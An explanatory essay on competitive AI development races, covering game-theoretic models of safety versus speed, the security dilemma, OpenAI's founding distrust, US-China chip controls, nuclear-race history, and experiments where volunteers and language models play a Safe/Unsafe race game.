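Today's developers release one model after another, which looks like a long race. They can watch each other, lose customers after an accident and try again with the next model. But if they come to believe that recursive self-improvement will soon decide the winner, they will act as though the race were short, and fear of a rival's response will restrain them much less. A regulator also has to know which kind of race it faces. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary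 Game Theory* (2022) describes later work from this line of research that found blanket penalties discouraged both useful and harmful risk-taking. Penalising unsafe behaviour only when a developer had voluntarily committed to safety largely avoided this problem.

### When safety research leads to more risk-taking

Better safety research may not make a race safer, because a developer can use it either to build the same AI more safely or to build a more powerful AI at the old level of risk. Economists call the second response risk compensation. A common example is a driver who goes faster because of a seat belt.

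The 2013 model can be used to estimate how strong the effect might be. Suppose a breakthrough lets every developer reach a safety level of 0.3 without losing any speed, while further safety slows them as much as before. With *μ* and *e* equal to 1, two developers would have chosen 0.5 without the breakthrough, and five would have chosen 0.2. The two still choose 0.5, because the trade-off between making a win safer and making it more likely is unchanged at that level, and they use the whole benefit to go faster. The five move up to 0.3, so the breakthrough makes only the more reckless race safer.

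Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes a similar result from a model by Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe. In the model, a safety improvement reduces risk when developers do not care about safety, because they already build the most powerful AI they can. Developers that had been limiting their AI's power because of the danger may respond to the improvement by building more powerful AI, so only a large improvement is sure to reduce risk in their case.

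Safety research can even make a disaster more likely overall. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) modelled two states competing to deploy a dangerous technology. One starts with more technical knowledge, and both learn over time. In each period a state can wait, deploy a weaker version if it understands one well enough, or deploy the most powerful version it can build. The most powerful version gives the state a better chance of winning but is more likely to cause a disaster that harms both. A state that waits long enough masters the technology and can then use it safely.

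In one of their examples, enmity is 0.3 and one state starts ahead. If deploying the most powerful version carries a 21% risk of disaster, both states can wait at first and deploy only the weaker version if the laggard catches up. With the draft's parameters, the race then has about a 4% chance of ending in disaster. If research reduces the risk of deploying the most powerful version to 16%, both states deploy it immediately, and the chance that the race ends in disaster rises to about 17%. Further research would lower that chance, but even if the risk of each deployment fell to the example's minimum of 5%, the race would still be slightly more dangerous than before the research began.

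Safety research could backfire in this way, but the example gives no reason to expect that it will. The example compares the least dangerous equilibrium in each situation, whereas states that were already deploying recklessly would benefit from any improvement in safety. High enmity makes such recklessness more likely, so it also makes safety research more likely to help. Modeling Cooperation wrote that a net increase in risk requires restrictive assumptions in its own version of the model and is highly unlikely in practice. A partial loss of the benefit is much more plausible. It would be most likely among developers that fear their strongest systems enough to delay them, which is roughly how several leading companies describe themselves.

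Developers can use computing power to improve either safety or performance. According to *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), lowering its price makes AI safer or more dangerous depending on which of the two improves faster with more computing power. A government that subsidised computing power to make AI safer would need to know which improves faster, or put conditions on how developers used it.

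### Whether a clear lead makes the race safer

If capabilities are public in the 2013 model, a bigger lead always makes the winner safer. Stafford and colleagues found that this holds only for some rivalries. When enmity is moderate, or when the laggard's technology has little chance of success, the laggard waits, and the race is safer than if the two were level. But a laggard that strongly fears losing and has a usable weapon may deploy it before understanding it. The leader may then take more risks too, to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster. In that case, the danger falls if the laggard catches up, because the laggard can reach the same performance with a version it understands better.

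The difference arises because a developer that is far enough behind in the 2013 model loses however many safety precautions it skips, while in the later model it always has some chance of success. Real AI development seems to fall between the two, since a company can release a model after too little testing but can't skip the computing power needed to train it. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that fear of falling behind also encouraged unsafe choices among human players.

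An American lead over China could therefore reduce the danger or increase it, depending on how badly the Chinese government thinks it would fare if it lost the race. A wide gap might persuade it to be patient if it expected to live tolerably under American leadership in AI, but could persuade it to deploy whatever systems it had if it expected domination. Policies that widen the lead while increasing enmity, as export restrictions might, have opposing effects on the danger.

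### One winner, and one source of danger

Armstrong and colleagues assume that one developer wins everything and that only its AI can cause a disaster. The AI market does not look like that at present. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of AI supply chains, found that a dozen suppliers shared the use of frontier models on one platform, and the largest had 19%. One platform is a small sample, but the rapid growth of both OpenAI and Anthropic also suggests that more than one developer can succeed.

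If several developers can prosper, each loses less by coming second, which works like lower enmity. At *μ* = 1, five developers choose complete safety once enmity, *e*, falls to 0.2. But a developer that expects a single dominant AI to replace today's shared market will still act as though coming second were a disaster.

If more than one developer succeeds, there is also more than one possible source of an accident. Emery-Xu and colleagues extended their model so that the loser's precautions affected the danger as well. If the two states' precautions count equally, the higher score always wins, and *μ* and *e* are both 1, each state chooses a safety level of 0.25, down from 0.5. A state's caution still reduces its own speed, but now provides only half of the protection. Sharing the danger therefore lowers safety, whereas sharing the prize raises it, and both can happen at once.

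### Whether safety always costs speed

Some precautions make a product better. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives the example of models that write out their reasoning before answering. This improves their performance and lets people see how they reached an answer. A company would want such a feature even if it had no interest in safety. The paper also notes that other safe designs lower performance, and recommends work to reduce that loss. The benefit of written reasoning could disappear if developers found that models performed better when they reasoned in a form people could not read.

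The models are therefore about precautions that cost developers more than they earn back. For frontier AI, these probably include long testing before release and certainly include delaying a model that seems to work. A company's record on reliability or customer safety may be weak evidence of how it would behave when a precaution offered nothing in return.

The conflict between speed and safety also depends on each developer's resources. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, modelled firms that divide limited resources between the two. When the industry's resources were split among more firms, the firms shifted towards speed. Giving each firm more resources always brought AGI sooner, but if there were few enough firms it could also make AGI safer, because they could put more into both.

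### Who a disaster would harm

In the 2013 model, a disaster ruins every developer equally, so a developer cannot protect itself by leaving the race. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that this could keep firms racing beyond a critical market size, even though they expected AGI to do them more harm than good. As Dziuda put it in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". This would explain why the head of a company might sincerely warn about AI while spending billions to build it.

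Less serious failures mostly hurt the company responsible. *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020), which builds on Han's race, treats AI risk as falling more on individual developers and users than on everyone. Suppose a disaster ruins only the developer that causes it, and leaves its rivals as well off as if that developer had won safely. Repeating the 2013 derivation with this assumption gives *s*\* = 1 − *e* + *μ*/*n*, again up to a maximum of 1. With five developers, enmity of 0.5 and *μ* of 1, safety rises from 0.4 to 0.7, because a developer no longer has to beat its rivals to escape their mistakes.

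When enmity is 1, however, the answer is still 0.2 with five developers. Making companies pay for the harm they cause would do little to slow a developer that considers losing as bad as ruin. A company also could not pay for a catastrophe that destroyed it along with everyone else.

Developers may also disagree about how bad a disaster would be. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that democracies might care more than autocracies about avoiding one. A careful state lowers its own safety when it faces a careless rival.

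### How much of the danger comes from the prize

Developers in these models hurry both because they want to win and because each bears only part of the harm its haste could cause. Gan (2026) tried to measure these two pressures separately in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. Gan modelled three companies during the period from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. When the companies raced, this period lasted 18 months and the chance of catastrophe was 75%. Under a common limit on the share of computing power that each devoted to making AI more capable, it lasted 69 months and the chance was about 4%.

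When Gan removed the contest for the prize but left each company ignoring the harm to the others, more than 90% of the gap between the two chances of catastrophe closed. The share is lower if the shared harm is dealt with first. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounted for 65% of the gap, or 44% when Gan started from a 25% chance of catastrophe. These figures illustrate a scenario and do not measure the actual industry. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, then made the contest strong enough to explain why companies would race at that speed.

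Gan also found that both pressures would disappear if every company immediately published everything it learned about making AI more capable. None could get ahead, and each would bear the full danger of its own discoveries because they would advance everyone's AI. The companies would slow to the same pace as under the common limit. In the 2013 model, by contrast, companies learn how far ahead their rivals are but don't gain the means to catch up. Real companies publish late and keep their most valuable findings to themselves, and anything they did publish would also reach foreign rivals not bound by any agreement.

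## How distrust between rivals speeds the race

In the 2013 model, enmity between developers is a fixed number set before the race begins. Real developers and governments form their opinions of each other during the race, mostly by watching what the other builds. They can see a new data centre or a record benchmark score, but they can't tell whether fear or ambition led to it, because either motive could produce the same result. If both sides assume the worst and speed up, each gives the other evidence for that assumption.

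### The security dilemma

Political scientists call this problem the security dilemma. Jervis (1978) argues in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* that it arises because many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe. A householder can put bars on the windows without endangering the neighbours, but a country that builds a navy to protect its own trade can also use it to cut off another country's. Before the First World War, the British complained that a superior German fleet would let Germany conquer Britain, while no British naval victory could threaten Berlin. Jervis thought this complaint was only partly justified, because although Germany did build its fleet against Britain, the British often forgot that their own navy threatened German trade and colonies.

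Jervis began with the stag hunt, another name for the assurance game, in which the fear of being the only one to hold back can keep both sides arming. This fear is strongest when a state could lose everything by holding back alone. In the American argument over the hydrogen bomb, opponents of a crash programme thought the United States could survive a Soviet lead, while supporters warned that if the Soviet Union got the weapon first, "catastrophe becomes all but certain". People who expect the winner of the AI race to dominate its rivals use the same reasoning as those supporters.

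Officials sometimes fail to consider restraint at all. In 1903 a British army memorandum on railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan compared the cases where only Britain built one, only Russia did, or both did. Jervis pointed out that it never mentioned the case where neither did, which made building look like the obvious choice.

The dilemma gets worse when leaders do not know they are in one. A government that knows its own intentions are peaceful may assume that its rival knows this too, and so take the rival's alarm as a sign of hostility rather than fear. When the US Senate considered the NATO treaty in 1949, Secretary of State Dean Acheson dismissed possible objections from other countries by citing the biblical line that the guilty flee when nobody pursues them.

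This mistake can change a developer's decision. Suppose A thinks there is a 20% chance that B wants to dominate and will race whatever A does, and an 80% chance that B will hold back if it feels safe. A is therefore 80% sure that B will hold back, well above the 50% it needs to hold back itself in the assurance game. A then builds a huge data centre to serve its customers, and B speeds up.

If B wanted to dominate, it would certainly have sped up. If A realises that its data centre looked threatening, it might think a peaceful B had a 90% chance of speeding up too. A then learns very little from B's reaction, and its estimate of the probability that B wants to dominate rises only from 20% to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9), or about 22%. A still has good reason to try to reassure B. But if A assumes B knows that A is harmless, it might give a peaceful B only a 10% chance of speeding up. The same reaction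 then raises A's estimate to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1), or about 71%, and A races. B can make the same mistake about A, so both can become 71% sure that the other wants to dominate when neither does.

The severity of the dilemma also depends on two conditions that Glaser's *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (1997) draws from Jervis: whether attacking is easier than defending, and whether outsiders can tell preparations for attack from preparations for defence. Nobody yet knows whether AI will favour attack or defence overall. Preparations for the two are hard to tell apart with AI, because a model that finds flaws in software can help a defender fix them or an attacker exploit them, and a data centre that trains it can also train models for medicine.

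It is also dangerous to assume that every rival is merely frightened, because reassurance that would calm a frightened rival gives an aggressive one time to prepare. Jervis noted that the British treated Hitler as a man with limited and legitimate grievances, partly because of how they understood the First World War.

### How distrust multiplied the developers

The emails of OpenAI's founders give an unusually full record of how this distrust works among companies. OpenAI (2024) published some of them in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*, and others became public through Musk's lawsuit against Altman. Each side chose emails that helped its case, but the founders wrote them years before the lawsuit.

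In May 2015 Altman told Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google" to do it first. He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI", according to *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. Google had bought DeepMind, the leading AI laboratory, the year before. Musk testified in 2026 that he had wanted a "counterpoint" to Google, which then had "all the money, all the computers and all the talent" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial*). He traced his distrust to an argument with Google's co-founder Larry Page, who he said had called him a "specieist" for preferring humans to digital life. He said OpenAI existed because of that insult (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*).

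OpenAI had to compete for staff from the start. On the day it was announced in December 2015, Altman told Musk he had heard that DeepMind would make everyone "massive counteroffers" to kill the new organisation. He proposed raising each person's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year, and the founding team soon got $100,000 more. In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind caused him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be very bad news, because he thought it wanted "one mind to rule the world". That week he also advised his colleagues that "it is far better to overestimate than underestimate competitors". This advice is sensible for a company that is afraid of losing, but if every developer follows it, each will believe that its rivals are closer than they are.

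Distrust also made the founders less willing to share what they learned. OpenAI had promised openness, but in January 2016 its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, wrote that it would make sense to become less open as AI got closer, in case somebody unscrupulous used published research to build an unsafe system, and Musk agreed. This secrecy would leave rivals guessing at OpenAI's progress, as OpenAI was guessing at DeepMind's.

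The founders soon became suspicious of each other in the same way. In 2017 they realised they needed billions of dollars for computing power and began planning a for-profit company. Musk wanted to own a majority of the shares, have initial control and be chief executive. Sutskever and Greg Brockman, another founder, replied that OpenAI's purpose was to avoid an "AGI dictatorship". They shared Musk's fear that Demis Hassabis of DeepMind could create one, but thought the terms would let Musk become a dictator himself. Musk resigned in February 2018, weeks after writing that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google", and started xAI in March 2023. The judge in his lawsuit remarked that he had built a company in the same field despite his warnings about the danger. KTVU's *Live updates* reported that she later dismissed his claims.

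Anthropic also came out of OpenAI, founded by seven of its leaders (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *In a trial pitting him against Elon Musk*, 2026). Amodei, one of the seven, said he left because he had lost trust in the sincerity of OpenAI's leadership, which made the main decisions about governance, safety studies and releases (The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO talks about being labeled a doomer, his OpenAI departure*). In June 2026 he said there was no point arguing with people whose vision he did not share and whom he did not trust, so each side should "go off and do your thing" (Business Today's *Why argue with someone when you don't have*, 2026).

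Each departure added a competitor. Google now faces OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and each of those faces the other three. A developer that is 90% sure that each of three rivals will hold back is 73% sure that they all will, which is still enough for it to hold back in the assurance game. If distrust reduces its confidence in each rival to 75%, its confidence in all three falls to 42%, and the developer races. A company founded out of distrust therefore makes restraint harder both because it adds a rival and because that rival already distrusts the others.

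The founders had motives besides distrust. Sutskever and Brockman admitted to Musk that the prospect of financial returns within two or three years had been driving their decisions. Altman may also have been right that somebody would build advanced AI whatever he did. The founders also had a defensible aim. Brockman argued in 2016 that many AI systems of similar ability could keep any one bad actor in check. They made it less likely that a single developer would dominate, but only by starting the kind of race that makes each developer less careful.

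### Chip controls and Chinese self-sufficiency

In July 2017 China's government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Musk forwarded an article about it to Brockman and Sutskever the next day, writing that China would "do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop" and that this might be another reason to change course. Brockman agreed, and proposed that OpenAI become a company in 2018 and eventually a government project. They already wanted more money, so the Chinese plan was at most an extra reason.

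The American government reacted more slowly. In 2021 a national commission on AI, chaired by Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt, recommended tighter export controls on chip-making equipment and five times as much military spending on AI. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes how, at about this time, American policymakers went from worrying that anyone might misuse advanced AI to worrying that China would reach AGI first. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips. The following month the government restricted sales to China of the best AI chips and the machines that make them.

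The US government kept tightening its chip export rules over the next two years. In April 2025, according to The Cairo Review, the Trump administration also banned exports of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to sell in China under the earlier rules.

To Washington, these measures look defensive, since they keep powerful chips from a rival's army. But the same chips run hospitals, factories and online shops, so to Beijing the controls can look like an attempt to hold back the whole Chinese economy. In 2023 China began requiring licences to export gallium and germanium, two metals used in making chips. The Communist Party's 2024 resolution on reform made overcoming foreign control of key technologies a national aim, and by 2026 Meituan had trained its model entirely on Chinese chips. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* calls the exchange of American controls and Chinese responses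 a "snowball effect" and warns that a cornered China will look for other forms of leverage, possibly around Taiwan.

China already wanted to be self-sufficient in chips before the controls. It set up a state fund for its chip industry in 2014 and set targets for domestic production in 2015, years before Sullivan's speech. But the controls showed Chinese companies that relying on American suppliers was as risky as their government had feared. According to Phenomenal World (2025), Biden's restrictions were at least as likely to have spurred Chinese innovation as to have contained it.

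Export controls on chips can provoke a rival and still slow it down. At a debate covered by IT Brief New Zealand, Lindsay Gorman of the German Marshall Fund quoted DeepSeek's chief executive as saying that his company's problem was bans on advanced chips, not money. The large American advantage in computing power suggests he meant it. The controls have probably lengthened the American lead while giving China a stronger reason to end its dependence on foreign chips, and the evidence does not show which effect will matter more in the long run.

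Relaxing the export controls may not undo the damage. By September 2025 the Trump administration planned to let Nvidia and AMD sell some chips to China in return for 15% of the revenue. Amodei called this "mortgaging our future as a country", according to Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025), while AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, wanted the world to build on American technology. Chinese buyers had seen the policy change twice within a year. As Jervis observed, leaders cannot bind their successors, so China has reason to keep building its own chips even when Washington is willing to sell.

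### How companies use the Chinese threat

American companies have often told their government that China will win unless it adopts the policies they want. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces this argument to 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook told the Senate that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. In 2024 a campaign funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that a Californian bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on the Trump administration's AI plan, and cited the rivalry in every proposal, including one for looser copyright rules on training data.

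Some of these claims were false or unsupported. According to a New Yorker report cited by Transformer, Altman warned American intelligence officials in 2017 of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said that OpenAI would need billions of dollars in public money to compete. One official later concluded that he was making a sales pitch.

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argues that companies now gain more from citing the Chinese threat. They first used it to resist privacy, antitrust and AI bills, and more recently it has also helped them win investment, subsidies and export controls on their rivals. Palantir and Scale AI, which sell AI to the armed forces, warned of Chinese progress while the Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. The Pentagon had its own reasons to worry about China, so this does not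 show that their lobbying caused the increase.

AI Now also reports that the export controls closed a huge market to Nvidia and Oracle, and that both companies objected. Officials who were only serving the industry would hardly have imposed those controls, which counts against the idea that companies simply invented the threat for profit. Companies seem to have exaggerated a fear that many officials already held, and some then lost sales because of the controls.

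People in China hear these arguments too. The Trump administration's 2025 plan opened by declaring that the United States was "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. The plan was published as an international AI conference was taking place in Shanghai. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America who was there, told Transformer that a Chinese participant had complained that the opening line made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety measures. This is one person's remark, reported second-hand, but it suggests how distrust on each side could reinforce distrust on the other. An American company cites China to avoid regulation, its government adopts the company's language, and Chinese officials who want to move fast can quote that language against colleagues who want to be careful.

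### Two races based on false beliefs

The United States has twice built nuclear weapons in response to a threat that turned out to be much smaller than it feared. In the early 1940s, many scientists joined the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb, because they thought Germany might build one first. But in 1942, as the American project expanded, German officials decided against an industrial effort to build a bomb. In November 1944, an American intelligence mission called Alsos reached Strasbourg and found the papers of the German physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker. The mission's scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, concluded from them that Germany had no bomb and was not close to one.

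The American project continued after Germany had given up on building a bomb. One physicist, Joseph Rotblat, left when he learned this at the end of 1944, but almost everyone else stayed. The United States was still at war with Japan, so it still had a reason to build the bomb. It tested its first in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered, and used two against Japan in August. Rotblat later recalled that General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, had said in March 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union. Soviet spies had been passing on the project's secrets, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, after the two countries had failed to agree on international control. Fear of Germany had started the American project, but it continued without that fear because by then the bomb had other uses and the United States had a new rival.

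After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, American intelligence agencies wrongly predicted that it would soon have hundreds of missiles that could reach the United States. The supposed American shortfall became known as the "missile gap".

| Date of estimate | Soviet long-range missiles |
|---|---|
| December 1957 | Up to 500 by mid-1962 at the latest |
| February 1960 | 140 to 200 by mid-1961 |
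| September 1961 | 10 to 25 launchers in place |
| Actual number in 1961 | 4 |

The analysts had estimated how many missiles Soviet factories could produce and assumed that the Soviet government would want to produce that many. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged the error by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. In the United States, John F. Kennedy campaigned for president on the missile gap, and the Air Force, which would operate the new American missiles, gave some of the highest estimates of the Soviet force. In the collection behind the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), the military historian Lawrence Freedman makes the related point that domestic pressures can lock states into competitions as much as real strategic need does.

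The United States got better information in 1961 but continued its build-up, eventually deploying 1,000 Minuteman missiles. The Soviet Union, now aware that the Americans knew how weak it was, sent shorter-range missiles to Cuba in 1962 and then built up its long-range force until it passed the American total around 1970. Khrushchev also wanted to protect Cuba, and the Soviet Union would probably have built more missiles anyway. Even so, the American build-up, which was meant to close a feared missile gap, was part of the reason one eventually appeared.

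### Whether race talk creates the race

Several critics think something similar is happening with AI. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, argue that talk of a race creates a security dilemma, because each country's spending looks aggressive to the other and provokes more spending. They quote the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, as saying that the risks of moving too slowly outweighed those of imperfectly aligned AI, meaning AI that does not reliably do what people intend. Verity Harding, who directs the AI and Geopolitics Project at Cambridge and was DeepMind's first global head of policy, calls the idea of an AI arms race "a self-fulfilling prophecy" (Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*). She accepts that countries will compete over AI, but thinks calling it an arms race makes them more nationalistic and less willing to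 cooperate.

Their case is strongest if China does not have the aims that Americans fear. Writing in The Wire China in 2025, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, argued that China was not racing to AGI. Most of its influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was imminent, and its leaders had not made AGI a national priority. The leaders wanted AI mainly to raise productivity and move the economy away from cheap exports. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke concluded that the race to AGI was between American companies, which used fear of Chinese AGI to justify it.

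Transformer, drawing on a paper that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote, found the same priorities in later documents. China's main strategy for AI, the AI+ Initiative, aims to spread AI through industry and does not mention AGI or superintelligence. In the five-year plan it released in March 2026, the government promised only to "explore development paths" for general AI. It had not made a concerted move to gather the country's computing power in one place, as a state project to build AGI would need to do. The Chinese term for AGI also means something closer to "general-purpose AI", a tool with many uses. The Cipher Brief's *America's AI Strategy* points out that China's developers are rival businesses with different aims, with ByteDance competing for Chinese consumers and MiniMax earning about 70% of its revenue by selling access to its models abroad.

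Other analysts think the rivalry would exist whatever people called it. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a hawkish American think tank, attributes it to the incompatible aims of the United States and China for the world order. It adds that China has a record of taking the benefits of trade agreements while avoiding their obligations, which would make some American distrust reasonable. Späth (2026), in *The Great AI Game*, argues that most countries can get useful AI without leading its development, but that the contest between the United States and China rewards whichever is first. He points to AI's already large military value. In February 2026 an American system helped planners select more than 1,000 targets in Iran within 24 hours. Chatham House treats AGI as the main goal of the competition between the two countries, and reports that Chinese investment in AI was due to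 reach $98 billion in 2025.

Chinese developers are trying to catch up. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models. The companies could use these exchanges to train their own models. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu (now Z.ai) and Alibaba have said they want to build AGI. The Chinese government's documents are therefore poor evidence of what the companies would do with more chips.

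Much of the disagreement comes from treating two claims as one. There is good evidence that China is competing with the United States in AI, including for military use, but much less that its government expects the first country to build AGI to dominate the world, or that it is organising the country to get there first. A government that mainly wants AI in its factories loses little by coming second, so it has less reason to cut corners and more reason to accept limits on the most powerful systems. If American officials assume that such a government wants to dominate, they will see its data centres as proof and may pass up an agreement that it would have kept.

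Talk of a race with China cannot be the whole cause of the race. When Altman wrote to Musk in 2015, he was worried about Google, and China did not come up until two years later. American companies would still race each other for money if nobody in Washington mentioned China. But the talk could change what Chinese leaders believe. American officials and executives keep saying that whoever builds AGI first will dominate the world, and they have backed this up by restricting chip exports and spending hundreds of billions of dollars. A Chinese leader who doubted in 2022 that AGI would bring such power has more reason to believe it now.

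Chinese intentions could change without any public announcement, and a secret project would not appear in a five-year plan. But such a project would have to take chips, electricity and researchers away from companies like Alibaba and ByteDance, which would be harder to hide. The United States could judge Chinese intentions better by watching for that shift than by counting how often either government talks about winning.

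## What experiments and company conduct show about risk-taking

The theoretical models of the race predict that fear of losing will make developers less careful. Researchers have tested this on volunteers and language models in a simple game, because nobody can make some companies race and keep others apart. Companies' promises and the time they spend testing new AI models also provide evidence, but much of it comes from the companies' own accounts.

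### A race between volunteers

Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han published the first of these experiments, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, in July 2026. (Han had also led the 2019 work on short and long races.) They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. Each player ran an imaginary company in a race against one other player.

In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe without seeing the other's choice. Safe moved a player forward 1 step and Unsafe 1.5 steps. Unsafe also paid more immediately: two Safe players earned 1 unit each, two Unsafe players earned 2 each, and an Unsafe player facing a Safe one earned 2.4 and left the other with 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one, for an average of nine rounds. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied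 players split the prize.

The winner could then lose all earnings from the race. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the player's group. With a 60% maximum, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of losing everything. Losers kept their small earnings, however often they had chosen Unsafe.

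The rules imply these average earnings for players who make the same choice in every round:

| Cap on risk | Safe against Safe | Unsafe against Safe | Safe against Unsafe | Unsafe against Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 5 | 61 |
| 60% | 59 | 49 | 5 | 27 |
| 90% | 59 | 12 | 5 | 7 |

Under the 10% cap, Unsafe is better whatever the rival does, and two Unsafe players earn slightly more than two Safe ones. The higher caps turn these choices into an assurance game, but players can also mix Safe and Unsafe across rounds. In a nine-round race under the 90% cap, a player who chooses Unsafe just once against a rival who never does wins with only a 10% chance of a setback and earns about 99 on average. As in the 2013 model, being slightly less careful than the other side is an advantage.

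From the second round on, players chose Unsafe 64% of the time under the 10% cap and 56% under each of the others. Before collecting data, the researchers had predicted that people would be more careful under the 90% cap than under the 60% cap, but they found no difference. They had also expected a player's general appetite for risk, measured with a choice of gambles, to matter, but it did not. The 10% group took more risks, by about a third of a standard deviation. However, the researchers added that group later, and 69% of its players were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% group. When they controlled for nationality and other personal characteristics, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

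The rival's last move mattered much more. A player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after the rival chose Unsafe as after the rival chose Safe. A player with a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe after a Safe move would have about a 70% chance after an Unsafe one.

The effect of falling behind was weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, being one step further behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third, enough to turn a 50% chance into 57%. This result was barely statistically significant, and it was not significant when the analysis left out players' first-round choices. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, those further ahead appeared to take slightly more risks. Players who often choose Unsafe get ahead by doing so, which makes it hard to separate the effect of their position from that of their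 habits.

Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, so another experiment needs to confirm them. The rules may also have encouraged players who were behind to take risks. Only winners suffered setbacks, so a player who expected to lose could choose Unsafe at little risk. In a real race, a developer that is losing could still cause a disaster.

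### The same race between language models

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, August 2026) reports how seven language models, none of them among the most capable today, played the game against copies of themselves. In the first five rounds, the share of Unsafe choices was 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, 22% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5 and 54% for GPT-5.4-nano. It was 56% for the volunteers and ranged from 73% to 83% for Google's three Gemini models.

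The models behind these averages played very differently from one another. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time under the 10% cap and almost never under the 90% cap, while GPT-5-nano chose it 12% to 15% of the time under all three caps. The volunteers varied much more than any single model did.

Theory did not predict the volunteers' behaviour well either. In an evolutionary model of the game, players choose Unsafe 99% of the time under the 10% cap, 98% under the 60% cap and 2% under the 90% cap. Fernández Domingos and Han could match their human data only by making players copy successful strategies very unreliably. In the best-fitting version, a player comparing their strategy with one that earned 50 units more would switch only 62% of the time.

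Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five players, using the two small OpenAI models. Risk-taking did not rise steadily as the number of players grew.

| Players | GPT-5-nano, share Unsafe | GPT-5.4-nano, share Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16% | 84% |
| 4 | 27% | 87% |
| 5 | 22% | 84% |

This experiment does not settle whether more rivals make a race more dangerous, because adding players also changed the payoffs and lengthened the instructions. The researchers also ran only ten races for each combination of model, cap and number of players.

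Falling behind had no consistent effect on how often the models chose Unsafe. GPT-5-nano chose it 20% of the time when leading and 33% when last. But when GPT-5-nano was told that its company's executive liked taking risks, the pattern reversed, with 63% when leading and 50% when last. GPT-5.4-nano played much the same way in every position. The description of the executive had a far larger effect than anything in the race. Changing it from the most cautious to the boldest raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model.

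The seven models in the main comparison may not have understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension on a different, smaller model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but it correctly worked out the new state of the race after a move only 22% of the time and the expected payoff 17% of the time. The seven models may have done better, but they were not given the same test, so their choices are poor evidence of strategy.

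Neither experiment can show how much competition increases risk-taking, because every player had a rival, with no comparison group developing the same technology alone. The volunteers played for a few pounds over about 20 minutes, and nobody outside the game could get hurt. Companies have investors, regulators and employees who may object, and they can negotiate with their rivals. The tendency to copy a rival's last move is the result most likely to apply outside the laboratory, since people do the same in many experiments with repeated prisoner's dilemmas and companies have written something similar into their safety policies.

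### Safety promises that depend on rivals

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company may not release a model with a "High" capability for severe harm until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. A model with a "Critical" capability needs safeguards during development too. In April 2025 OpenAI added an exception, writing in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that "we may adjust our requirements" if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

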